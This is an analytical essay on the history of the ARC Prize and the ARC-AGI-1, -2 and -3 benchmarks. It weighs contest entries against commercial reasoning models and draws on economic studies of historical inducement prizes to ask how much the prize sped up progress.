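Companies that sell language models have strong reasons to improve them that are unrelated to the prize, so their models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 give a rough idea of what would have happened without it. If these models would soon have solved the puzzles anyway, a lack of tools explains much of the slow period. The comparison is far from perfect, because the companies knew about ARC and at least one trained a model on its public tasks.

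### Plain prompting in 2024

During the contest, ARC Prize tested several commercial models with one standard prompt and without the extra software that Greenblatt and Berman built around them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the scores as of mid-September.

| Model | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 18% | 21.2% | 4.2 |
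| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 14% | 21% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 4.5% | 8% | 1.1 |

The best commercial model of September 2024 roughly tied with the 2020 contest winner, which had scored 17% on the same semi-private tasks. The contest record was already about 46% by then, so the rise in scores that summer did not come from people simply giving the puzzles to a commercial model.

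The two o1 models were the first that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, which made o1-preview slow. Its four-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be due to chance, since the test had only 100 tasks. ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI had gone from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and expected such models to keep struggling with puzzles that needed new reasoning. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, neither version scored above 32%, a little below MindsAI's record from 2023.

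### The o3 preview

On 20 December 2024, 40 days after the contest's code deadline, OpenAI announced a successor called o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that an early version, now known as the o3 preview, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The previous record on that set was Berman's 53.6%, and a 22-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Two weeks before the announcement, the organisers had called the contest's outcome strong evidence that a solution did not yet exist.

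The higher score also passed the contest's 85% target, but o3 could not win the grand prize. As *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains, it runs on OpenAI's own servers, so nobody could test it on the private set.

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens, or very roughly 40,000 words. Going from six attempts to 1,024 took about 172 times as much computing and added 12 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt gained more per doubling from extra programs, although gains are harder at higher scores. With six attempts, the preview already scored far above every earlier system, so running more attempts doesn't explain its lead.

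The cost is hard to determine because OpenAI never sold this version. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted an initial figure of $6,677 for six attempts at each of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or about $17 per task. ARC Prize has since changed the assumed price twice. Its current estimates for the semi-private set are $26 per task with six attempts and $4,560 per task with 1,024. By comparison, it paid people roughly $5 per task.

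At the current price, the six-attempt run on both sets would cost about $11,600, slightly more than the $10,000 limit under which ARC Prize gave it first place on the side leaderboard. The run with 1,024 attempts was far over the limit even at the earlier price.

ARC Prize wrote in the same post that a large combination of the low-cost Kaggle programs could by then score 81% on the private set. If one program chose among their answers, the contestants together had matched the six-attempt preview at a small fraction of the cost. But ARC Prize doesn't explain how it combined the programs. If it counted every task that any of them solved, as it did to get 49% for the 2020 contest, 81% is well above what a real entry could have scored.

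### What OpenAI had changed

A model like GPT-4o usually starts on its answer at once, while a reasoning model first writes out a long chain of thought. Given the two-by-two puzzle from ARC Prize's guide, a reasoning model might write that the first output repeats the only colour in the input, and propose filling the grid with that colour as the rule. It would then check the rule against the other two examples before answering with four 8s. If a check failed, it could try another rule.

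Earlier models could also produce chains of thought, but these often contained mistakes. OpenAI has said that it used reinforcement learning to improve them. In outline, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the chains of thought that end in good answers more likely. ARC Prize supposed that many of these problems came from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Chollet speculated that o3 also searches through many chains of thought while a second model judges them.

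The reasoning models' method owed little to the contestants. The best contestants relied on test-time training, whereas a reasoning model keeps its weights fixed and works on a puzzle by writing text. The timing also makes influence unlikely. Chollet himself recalled that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted at similar research in June 2023, a year before the prize launched.

DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a system for mathematical proofs, in July 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview in September. ARC Prize described the shift towards such systems as "in part catalyzed by ARC Prize". The contest opened only in June, so it can hardly have started the research behind AlphaProof or o1-preview, though it may have changed how people talked about such systems.

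Chollet saw o3 as proof that AI had needed a new idea. He argued that larger versions of the models of 2019 to 2023 would not have been enough, and GPT-4o's score of 5% supports him. This fits the missing-tools explanation better than the difficulty explanation, because the new idea was a general way of training models. OpenAI would have had good reason to pursue it for mathematics and programming even if ARC had never existed.

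### Did OpenAI aim at ARC?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 tasks, and gave no further details. ARC Prize did not test a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped. (A later post by ARC Prize speaks of 75% of the whole "ARC-AGI-1 dataset", probably a loose description of the same 300 tasks.)

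OpenAI evidently thought the result was important. The company invited ARC Prize to present it alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mark Chen, the head of research, on the last of 12 days of product announcements. It probably would not have done so without the publicity of the previous six months.

Using ARC in a product announcement doesn't mean that OpenAI designed the model around it, though. Three hundred small puzzles can only have been a tiny part of the training material for a model also meant for mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI may have given them extra weight, but it has not said whether it did.

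Training on ARC puzzles seems to have limited value by itself. MindsAI's main model solved only 5% of the private set before voting and retraining. That model was much smaller than o3 and may have learned less from each puzzle, but 300 extra puzzles seem far too few to explain the jump from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7%.

The rules allowed training on those tasks, and the contestants had done it too, so it gave the o3 preview no unfair advantage over the ARChitects. Comparing the o3 preview with GPT-4o and o1-preview is more doubtful, because ARC Prize tested those two as general models that nobody was known to have prepared for the puzzles.

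### The version that people could buy

The version of o3 that OpenAI released to customers on 16 April 2025 is a better guide to what would have happened without the prize. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC, but ARC Prize considers some indirect exposure likely because the public tasks are widely available online (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025).

The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. At the high setting it answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of those right, but it tended to return answers to easier tasks first, so ARC Prize gave that setting no official score. A smaller model released at the same time, o4-mini, scored 42% at medium, about what Greenblatt had achieved by having GPT-4o write thousands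 of programs per puzzle.

The medium score is nearly identical to Berman's on the same tasks and to the ARChitects' on the private set. So five months after the contest closed, anyone could pay for a general-purpose model that had no preparation for the puzzles and did about as well as the contest's best entries.

Training on ARC accounts for an unknown share, possibly a small one, of the gap of almost 23 points between the preview and the released version. OpenAI also changed the underlying model, reduced the computing per answer, added image processing and tuned the released version for chat. Some of these changes could easily have lowered the score.

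### ARC-AGI-1 in 2026

By the summer of 2026, commercial models could solve nearly all the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% on 24 July. The model also solved all but four or five of the 400 public evaluation tasks, depending on the setting. The paid workers tested by LeGris and colleagues averaged about 60% on those tasks.

A week later, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, reached 89.0% at two cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. Entrants to the 2024 contest could spend about ten cents per task and needed 85% for the grand prize. The figures aren't directly comparable because two cents is the price of using the model on large modern machines, while contest entries had to fit on Kaggle's old processors.

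| Date | Model | Semi-private set | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium | 53% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 75% | $0.49 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max | 89.0% | $0.02 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |

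Within a year, Gemini 3 Pro matched the score of the cheaper o3 preview run at about a fiftieth of the price. DeepSeek's model then scored 14 points higher at about a twenty-fifth of Gemini's price. The Gemini figures come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

The later scores are less useful for judging what the prize did, because ARC was famous by then and companies had many opportunities to train on it. ARC's files store colours as digits, with 3 usually displayed as green. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models have used the correct colours without being told which digit stood for which colour, which suggests that ARC material was in their training data.

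The semi-private tasks have also become less secret, since each test of a commercial model sends them to that company's servers. ARC Prize requires companies not to keep the data, but it relies on them to comply. Leaks could have inflated some of the later scores, but they can hardly explain a rise from 18% to 97.5% across models from several competing companies.

### Similar puzzles without a prize

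If the prize was what made companies' models good at ARC, the same models should have improved more slowly on similar tests that offered no money. The closest such test is ConceptARC, which uses ARC's format but groups its puzzles by concept, such as copying or counting. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 19% of ConceptARC's test grids. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger et al., 2025) reports that o3 was about as accurate as people on ConceptARC when it received the grids as text.

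Models therefore improved on ConceptARC over much the same period as on ARC-AGI-1, although ConceptARC had no prize. But the two tests are so similar that practice on ARC's public tasks should also help with ConceptARC, so this is weak evidence about whether the prize caused the gains on ARC-AGI-1. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rules they had used, and found that correct answers often relied on accidental features of the grids.

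Raven's matrices, which psychologists have used in intelligence tests since the 1930s, are less closely related. They show a three-by-three array of patterns with the last one missing. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (*Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, 2023) replaced the patterns with digits and found that GPT-3 did at least as well as university students. GPT-3 thus reached human level on one kind of abstract puzzle before reasoning models appeared and without any contest, but it scored 0% on ARC.

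Progress has been slower on Bongard problems, which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised in the 1960s. Each one shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to work out what separates the groups. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst et al., 2025) reports that, of 100 such problems, o1 solved more than GPT-4o but still fewer than half.

Models reached human level on these tests at very different times, and whether a test had a prize doesn't explain the order. The format seems to matter more. Digit versions of Raven's matrices suit a language model well, while Bongard problems require it to interpret drawings. ARC sits between the two, since people see its grids as pictures but most models receive them as rows of digits. Three tests are far too few to separate the effect of a prize from their other differences.

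### How much time the prize saved

On one reading of this history, the contest made little difference to when the puzzles were solved, because o3 would have been built without it. The contest's best score stood for 40 days before o3, a general model, beat it by 20 points with a method that took nothing from the contestants' work.

On the other reading, the 40-day figure is misleading because the prize had made ARC famous enough for OpenAI to train on it and spend heavily on a demonstration. The released version of o3 partly avoids this problem because it scored 53% without direct training on the puzzles. By that comparison, the prize brought a score in the mid-fifties forward by about five months. Someone who distrusts every OpenAI result could use Gemini 3 Pro instead, which gives an estimate of a year. Both estimates could be too low if attention to ARC also influenced these later models,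 for example by encouraging companies to test for this sort of reasoning during development. The size of that effect is unknown because there are no commercial models from a world without the prize to compare them with.

A saving of five months to a year is small compared with the four slow years before the launch, which supports the view that the stall ended because the missing tools arrived. It is much weaker evidence about whether people neglected the puzzles earlier. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, so ARC scores would have risen eventually without any special effort. But special effort might still have helped in 2021 or 2022, when plain language models were close to useless on the puzzles but program search had room to improve.

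## The later rounds as repeat experiments

When ARC Prize opened its second contest in March 2025, neglect could no longer plausibly explain low scores. OpenAI had used the puzzles to introduce o3, startups were working on them, and the leading teams of 2024 had stayed on. The organisers replaced the test with ARC-AGI-2 that month and with ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Both times, AI systems initially scored close to zero, and many experienced people were ready to work on the new version. If progress had been slow in earlier years mostly because too few people were working on the puzzles, scores on the new versions should have risen quickly with existing methods.

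### Puzzles designed to defeat program search

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format as its predecessor, so the old programs can run on it unchanged. Chollet and his co-designers began work on it in late 2021, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*, and one of their aims was to leave out tasks that brute-force search could solve.

In one of the new tasks, the solver must crop the grid to a framed rectangle, rescale several coloured objects, and put each into the hole of the same shape inside the frame. A program that does this must treat every object differently, whereas icecuber's search applied short chains of operations to whole grids. In other tasks, the solver must place objects one after another and can't work out where the fifth goes until the first four are in place. In another, the colour of a shape's outline determines whether the shape goes to the left or the right.

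AI systems also did badly on tasks where symbols have a meaning specific to that task. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key for colouring the other shapes. A shape with three holes, for example, takes the colour of the rectangle with three holes.

The new tasks took people longer but were manageable. The designers tested 407 members of the public and kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. Participants correctly solved about two-thirds of the test grids they attempted and took 2.7 minutes per task on average. Their accuracy was a little higher than that of the online workers in the study by LeGris and colleagues on the old evaluation tasks, though the new testers were in a supervised room and earned $5 for each correct answer.

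The best programs of earlier years failed almost completely. These are the scores on the semi-private sets of the two versions in May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 56% | 2.5% |
| o3 as released, medium | 53% | 3% |
| icecuber, 2020 | 17% | 1.6% |

A score of 2.5% on 120 tasks means three tasks solved, and the designers treat any score below 5% as noise. Much of the skill behind the 2024 scores evidently applied only to the older, simpler puzzles.

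### The 2025 contest

ARC Prize 2025 is the best round to compare with 2024 because almost the same number of teams took part (1,455, against 1,430 the year before). They submitted 15,154 entries, about 15% fewer than in 2024, while the number of papers nearly doubled to 90. The contest lasted just over seven months, and each entry had 12 hours to solve 240 tasks on four L4 processors, a much newer type than the P100. The organisers put the winner's computing cost at 20 cents per task, about twice what contestants could spend in 2024.

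The winning score was 24.03%, about 21 points above the 2.5% scored by the ARChitects' old program. The gains in the 2020 and 2024 contests were almost the same. The tests differ too much for this similarity to mean much, but entrants finished far below 85% each time.

NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, took first place with an improved version of the method that the ARChitects had published after the 2024 contest. The team trained a language model on many synthetic puzzles, used test-time training during the contest run, and combined the model with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

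NVARC's language model had four billion weights, half as many as the one the ARChitects used in 2024, yet its system scored almost ten times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as theirs had. The gain therefore didn't come from using a larger model, although a newer one might have helped. Chollet and colleagues emphasise the role of the synthetic puzzles. NVARC also benefited from the rule that winners must publish their code, since both main parts of its system came from other people's open work.

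The ARChitects came second with a new kind of model. Their 2024 system wrote each grid one cell at a time, whereas the new one starts from a grid with hidden cells, fills them in and revises the result over several passes. MindsAI came third with a more elaborate version of test-time training. Barbadillo, who had tied at 40% in 2024, came fifth. So three of the five prize-winning teams had been among the leaders the year before, and the number of serious competitors may have grown even less than the number of teams.

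The 2025 rules also make it possible to check how much contestants gain from making many entries on the same tasks. In 2024, both the live and final scores came from the private set. In 2025, the live leaderboard used the semi-private set, and teams received a score on the private set only after publishing their code.

| Team | Live leaderboard | Final private score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | – | 24.03% |
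| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
| Lonnie | – | 6.67% |
| Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |

The live figures come from a leaderboard that Chollet and colleagues published. Giotto.ai, a company that does not appear among the prize winners, was first with 27.08%. The three teams with both scores lost an average of three points on the fresh tasks. Chance could explain each drop, because a score of 15% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about three points, but all three scores fell, as they would if repeated entries had inflated the live scores. The average loss is smaller than the six points deducted earlier for luck and tuning in 2024, which suggests that the deduction was on the high side. The comparison is rough, though, because luck has less effect on lower scores.

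### Commercial systems on ARC-AGI-2

Commercial models improved faster than the contest entries. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the semi-private tasks in May 2025. By 5 December, ARC Prize had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 per task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, for $0.81 per task.

A startup called Poetiq raised Gemini's score to 54% without changing the model. Its software has the model propose solutions and then correct them, much as Greenblatt's had done with GPT-4o. This cost about $31 per task, 150 times as much as NVARC's entry. Later that month, Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

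The number of contestants was nearly constant over this period, so it can't explain why commercial systems' scores rose from 3% to 54% in seven months. Attention inside the companies might. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores in their own model documentation in 2025, which gave them a reason to improve those scores.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could do that. The company asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, and trains the model on the reasoning behind them. After millions of rounds, the practice puzzles would cover so many possible rules that a hidden task would seldom be very new to the model. The organisers believe something like this happened with commercial models on both older versions, on purpose or by accident. If they are right, part of the fast rise came from attention to ARC, but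 only companies with models already good enough to write and solve the puzzles could have used this method.

### Four teams above 85%

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the gap between the best scores and 85% on ARC-AGI-2 was "primarily bottlenecked by engineering". They thought new ideas were needed only to solve the puzzles as efficiently as people do. Within a year, the results of the 2026 contest confirmed their claim about engineering.

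*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. With 120 tasks, the 95% interval around that score runs from about 86% to 96%, so Chen is unlikely to have beaten the 85% target by luck. Tufa Labs, the company that MindsAI had joined, came second, and two more teams also passed 85%. The winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection.

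Chen received the first ARC grand prize, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. The organisers had promised to pay it to the best team in 2026 whether or not anyone reached 85%, because this was the last contest on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a page from before the launch, listed $425,000 for first place and another $200,000 for the first team above 85%. The bonus must have changed afterwards, since Faisal reports that the four teams shared $150,000. Chen won about $450,000 in all, including money for a paper.

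Unlike in 2025, effort did not stay constant in 2026. The two competitions that year, one for each new version of the test, drew a total of 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, about six times as many of each as in 2025. Some teams entered both, so the number of different teams was lower. The paper track received 708 submissions, almost eight times as many as the year before. The advertised first prize had grown from $25,000 to $425,000, and unlike the old grand prize, it was certain to be won.

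The rise from 24% to 91% came in a year with several times as many teams, far more guaranteed money, NVARC's published code to build on, and better models. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but that explanation is too general to show how much each of the factors above contributed. Two lower-scoring entries give a little more evidence, because neither relied on a large language model to solve the puzzles.

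One network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the leaderboard. It was less than a fiftieth the size of NVARC's language model and scored over ten points higher than NVARC's winning result, though on a different set of tasks. A model that size would have fitted easily on the machines of 2020.

The other used no neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for the shortest set of rules that reproduces a puzzle's grids. It repeatedly alters its best candidates, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the changes. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, about the same as MindsAI's private score in 2025, using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Icecuber's program had scored 1.6% on the semi-private set. The sets differ, but the designers matched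 their difficulty for people to within about one percentage point, so better search probably explains most of the gap.

Program search still had room to improve after six years, even on puzzles chosen to resist it. Case and Danger's program combined with NVARC's scored 31.53% on the leaderboard. This supports the idea that people gave up on search too early, although the score is only a third of the way to the target.

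Anthropic's Claude models helped Case and Danger with their code and research, and no team had such help in 2020. The contest bans internet access only while an entry is running, so any team could have used a commercial model beforehand to write its program or its practice puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex had found a considerable market by March 2026. A team of two could therefore get through much more work than the same team in 2020, so the number of teams understates the effort that went into the 2026 contest. Better models also make it harder to separate the effects of neglect from those of missing tools, because they can now do some of the work that would once have needed more people.

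### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays small games instead of completing grids. Each turn it sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and makes one move: one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the moves do or how to win, so it has to find out by trying things. The later levels of each game combine what it learned in the earlier ones.

The foundation set up its own game studio to build the test. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private, and the hidden ones are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished. To rule out success by luck, they also ran random players for up to a million moves. A random player may still finish the first level, which works as a tutorial.

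Scores depend on how few moves the solver needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* moves and an AI system takes *a*, the system's score for that level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

with a limit on the extra credit for beating people. A system that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

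This makes early progress almost invisible. Suppose a model finishes only the first level of each five-level game and takes four times as many moves as a person. The first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the model earns 1/16 of the credit for that level, so its total is about 0.4%. At the launch on 25 March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model could score this low and still have some understanding of the games, and a later rise in scores will look more sudden than the improvement behind it.

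The scale is also demanding for people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The 100% figure for humans means that people can finish every game and that a typical successful player sets the standard on each level.

### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

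The table shows how commercial models scored on the semi-private games. In the standard setup, every model gets the same simple instructions and can pass only visible notes from one move to the next. The other column shows scores from a setup that uses the memory features of the model's own provider.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
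| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal.

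OpenAI looked into the July score because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. It found that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 pictures at most.

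OpenAI changed two settings. The first kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The second, called compaction, replaced the older part of a long record with a summary instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that an official score understates its model's ability, but ARC Prize later found a gap in the same direction with GPT-6 Astra and now publishes both kinds of result.

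Better software around the model could raise scores on the public games even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way. The same model, with unchanged weights, had scored 13.3% on the same games with the official software.

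Results on public games can be misleading, however, because developers can study those games while building their software. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to write software for three of the public games and then tested it on others. With this software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another.

The rise from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September came mainly from a better model. Both scores come from the standard setup, so the new settings can't explain it. GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording the position of each object, the effect of each control and the remaining steps. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning effort setting. At the highest setting, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

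The 99.9% run was still expensive at about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while people in the foundation's tests received about $13 per game attempted and $5 per game completed.

### What the contestants used on the games

Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. Fields Model came second, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The winning score fell within the range that the strongest commercial models reached in the standard setup in December, although contestants could not call those models over the internet.

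Tufa Labs had won a smaller contest in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden preview games. Its entry, StochasticGoose, was a small network that learned which moves changed the picture and then explored as many of them as it could. For the 2026 contest, the company switched to a language model. Its entry at the end of June, The Duck, turned each game into Python variables, wrote and ran code to investigate them, chose a move and looked at the result. It won the first of two mid-contest prizes.

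Much of The Duck's success came from models that other people had built. According to ARC Prize, it ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, and Tufa Labs credited its gains to better base models and the ability to view images. The team's hand-written tools made the results worse. The next two entries both used a free template from the organisers but replaced its model with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The third-place team had added software to generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run had that software switched off.

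This is what we would expect if missing tools had been holding scores back. The hardware mattered too, because Qwen 3.6 takes up 27 gigabytes when stored at one byte per weight and would not have fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory on the P100 that contestants used in 2024.

### How long each version lasted

Systems reached high scores much faster on the later versions than on the first. The table shows the time from each version's release to the first scores above 50% and 85% on hidden tasks, by any kind of system.

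| Version | Released | Time to 50% | Time to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 59 months | 61 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 8 months | at most 19 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 5 months | 5 months with the provider's setup |

For ARC-AGI-1, the 50% figure assumes that the contest record passed 50% in October 2024, and the 85% figure is for the o3 preview. For ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's 54% was the first score above 50%, and the four contest teams had passed 85% by the deadline of 2 November 2026. Commercial systems may have passed 85% months earlier, since The Decoder described ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated when ARC-AGI-3 launched. In the standard setup, no model had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by early December, more than eight months after its release.

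These times make the later systems look somewhat better than they should. ARC-AGI-2 used the same format as ARC-AGI-1, so its contestants already had five years of code and practice material. People could play preview versions of three ARC-AGI-3 games from July 2025, and counting from then would raise the five-month figure to more than 13 months. The scores also measure different things. A system that finished every level of ARC-AGI-3 with 41% more moves than a typical person would score 50%, whereas the older versions gave no credit for speed or for a nearly correct grid.

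Even so, the gap between five years and eight months is far too large for such details to explain. Attention could account for some of it, because ARC-AGI-2 had more than a thousand teams from the start, while ARC-AGI-1 lost most of its audience after 2020. The first contest on each benchmark ended with a record in the low twenties. The ARC-AGI-1 record then rose about 14 points in three and a half years, after most of the teams had left, while the ARC-AGI-2 record rose 67 points in the year after its 2025 contest, as the field grew several times over.

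But the people who stayed in 2020 had no capable language model to retrain, no generator of practice puzzles and no assistant to write code for them. The 2025 round also suggests that attention alone doesn't produce high scores on a difficult test. Roughly 1,450 teams had seven months and the 2024 winners' code to copy, but they reached only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, well short of its target.

The same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3 over a shorter period. The prize fund was $2 million, the organisers were famous and every leading company knew about the test, yet the best verified commercial score was still below 1% in May 2026, two months after the launch. The score then rose mainly when companies released better models. The same would probably have happened to ARC-AGI-1 if it had been famous in 2020. Contestants then would have waited years for a model worth building on, though, whereas companies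 released several stronger models within months in 2026.

Model size alone would not have been enough. *ARC-AGI-2* notes that companies scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the record stayed around 34%. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest models did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026 if they could not adapt or reason at length before answering. People could have supplied some of that adaptation or reasoning themselves, as Greenblatt did for GPT-4o and Poetiq did for Gemini. The later rounds therefore make neglect a more convincing explanation for the low scores of 2023 and early 2024 than for those of 2020 to 2022, because by 2023 there were models that this kind of work could improve, but few people were doing it.

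## What other contests show about effort and the speed of progress

ARC Prize 2024 was a single contest, and nobody knows how scores would have changed that year without it. Economists have studied other contests where they could compare many prizes, or thousands of groups of competitors. These studies give a better idea of how much extra effort usually speeds up progress.

Knoop told Sequoia Capital's hosts that prizes can be "outrageously effective" in a narrow set of cases. A shortage of ideas must be what holds progress back, one person or a small team must be able to make the breakthrough, and other people must be able to check it quickly and build on it. He thought ARC met all of these conditions.

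In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument that could measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem largely alone, but it took him decades of experiments. He then had to wait until 1773 for part of the money because of a bitter dispute over the conditions of the award (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, 2011).

Knoop's conditions also don't include the tools available to researchers. In the same interview, he said that Greenblatt's method of sampling thousands of programs from GPT-4o would have been impossible three or four years earlier. A prize offered in 2021 could therefore have met all his conditions without producing that method.

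### A century of prizes for farm machinery

From 1839 to 1939, the Royal Agricultural Society of England held shows where inventors competed for money and medals. The society announced its prizes a year in advance. Brunt and colleagues collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and matched them with British patents. They sorted the machines into 12 categories and checked whether each category attracted more entries and patents in years when it had more prizes.

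This comparison would be misleading if the society had favoured machines that inventors were already improving quickly. But between 1856 and 1872 it rotated the prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle, regardless of what inventors were doing, so the results from those years are the most reliable.

| Change in the prizes | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 | Renewed patents, 1856–1872 |
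|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | +7% | less than +1% | – |
| One more medal | +12% | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +12% to +16% | +23% |

Owners had to pay £50 to keep a patent in force after three years, so renewal suggests that the invention was valuable. Some estimates of the medals' effect become much less certain once the economists account for prize money, because the society often offered both for the same machines. The prizes attracted entrants more reliably than they produced inventions, and over the whole century the economists found no clear effect on patents.

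Medals seem to have mattered more than money. When the society offered twice as many cash prizes of the same average value, entries rose by 23%, but larger prizes attracted slightly fewer entries. The typical cash prize was only about a third of the price of a winning machine. Inventors seem to have wanted the society's approval, which they could use in advertising.

These figures allow a rough check on why so many teams entered ARC Prize 2024. The advertised prize money was 11 times that of 2023. If each doubling attracts 7% more entries, that increase would have added about a quarter to the number of teams, but the number rose almost fivefold. Farm machinery contests differ greatly from Kaggle competitions, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the other evidence that publicity mattered more than cash.

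Brunt and colleagues found no sign that prizes made people who entered or patented repeatedly switch categories. This matters because a prize can draw inventors away from other work without increasing the total amount of invention. A gold medal was associated with 36% more renewed patents even among inventors who never entered the shows, perhaps because they learned from the list of prizes which machines farmers wanted.

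The economists could not rule out that some inventors held back finished work until the right year for a prize. MindsAI may have been in a similar position before the 2024 launch, when it had no contest to enter.

In 1852, the same society also offered £1,000 for a fertiliser as good as Peruvian guano at about £5 a ton, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. The prize was 20 times the society's average, and demand for guano was very high, but no such product appeared and nobody won. Chemists did not have the tools to make nitrogen fertiliser from the air on an industrial scale until the early twentieth century, about half a century after the prize was offered.

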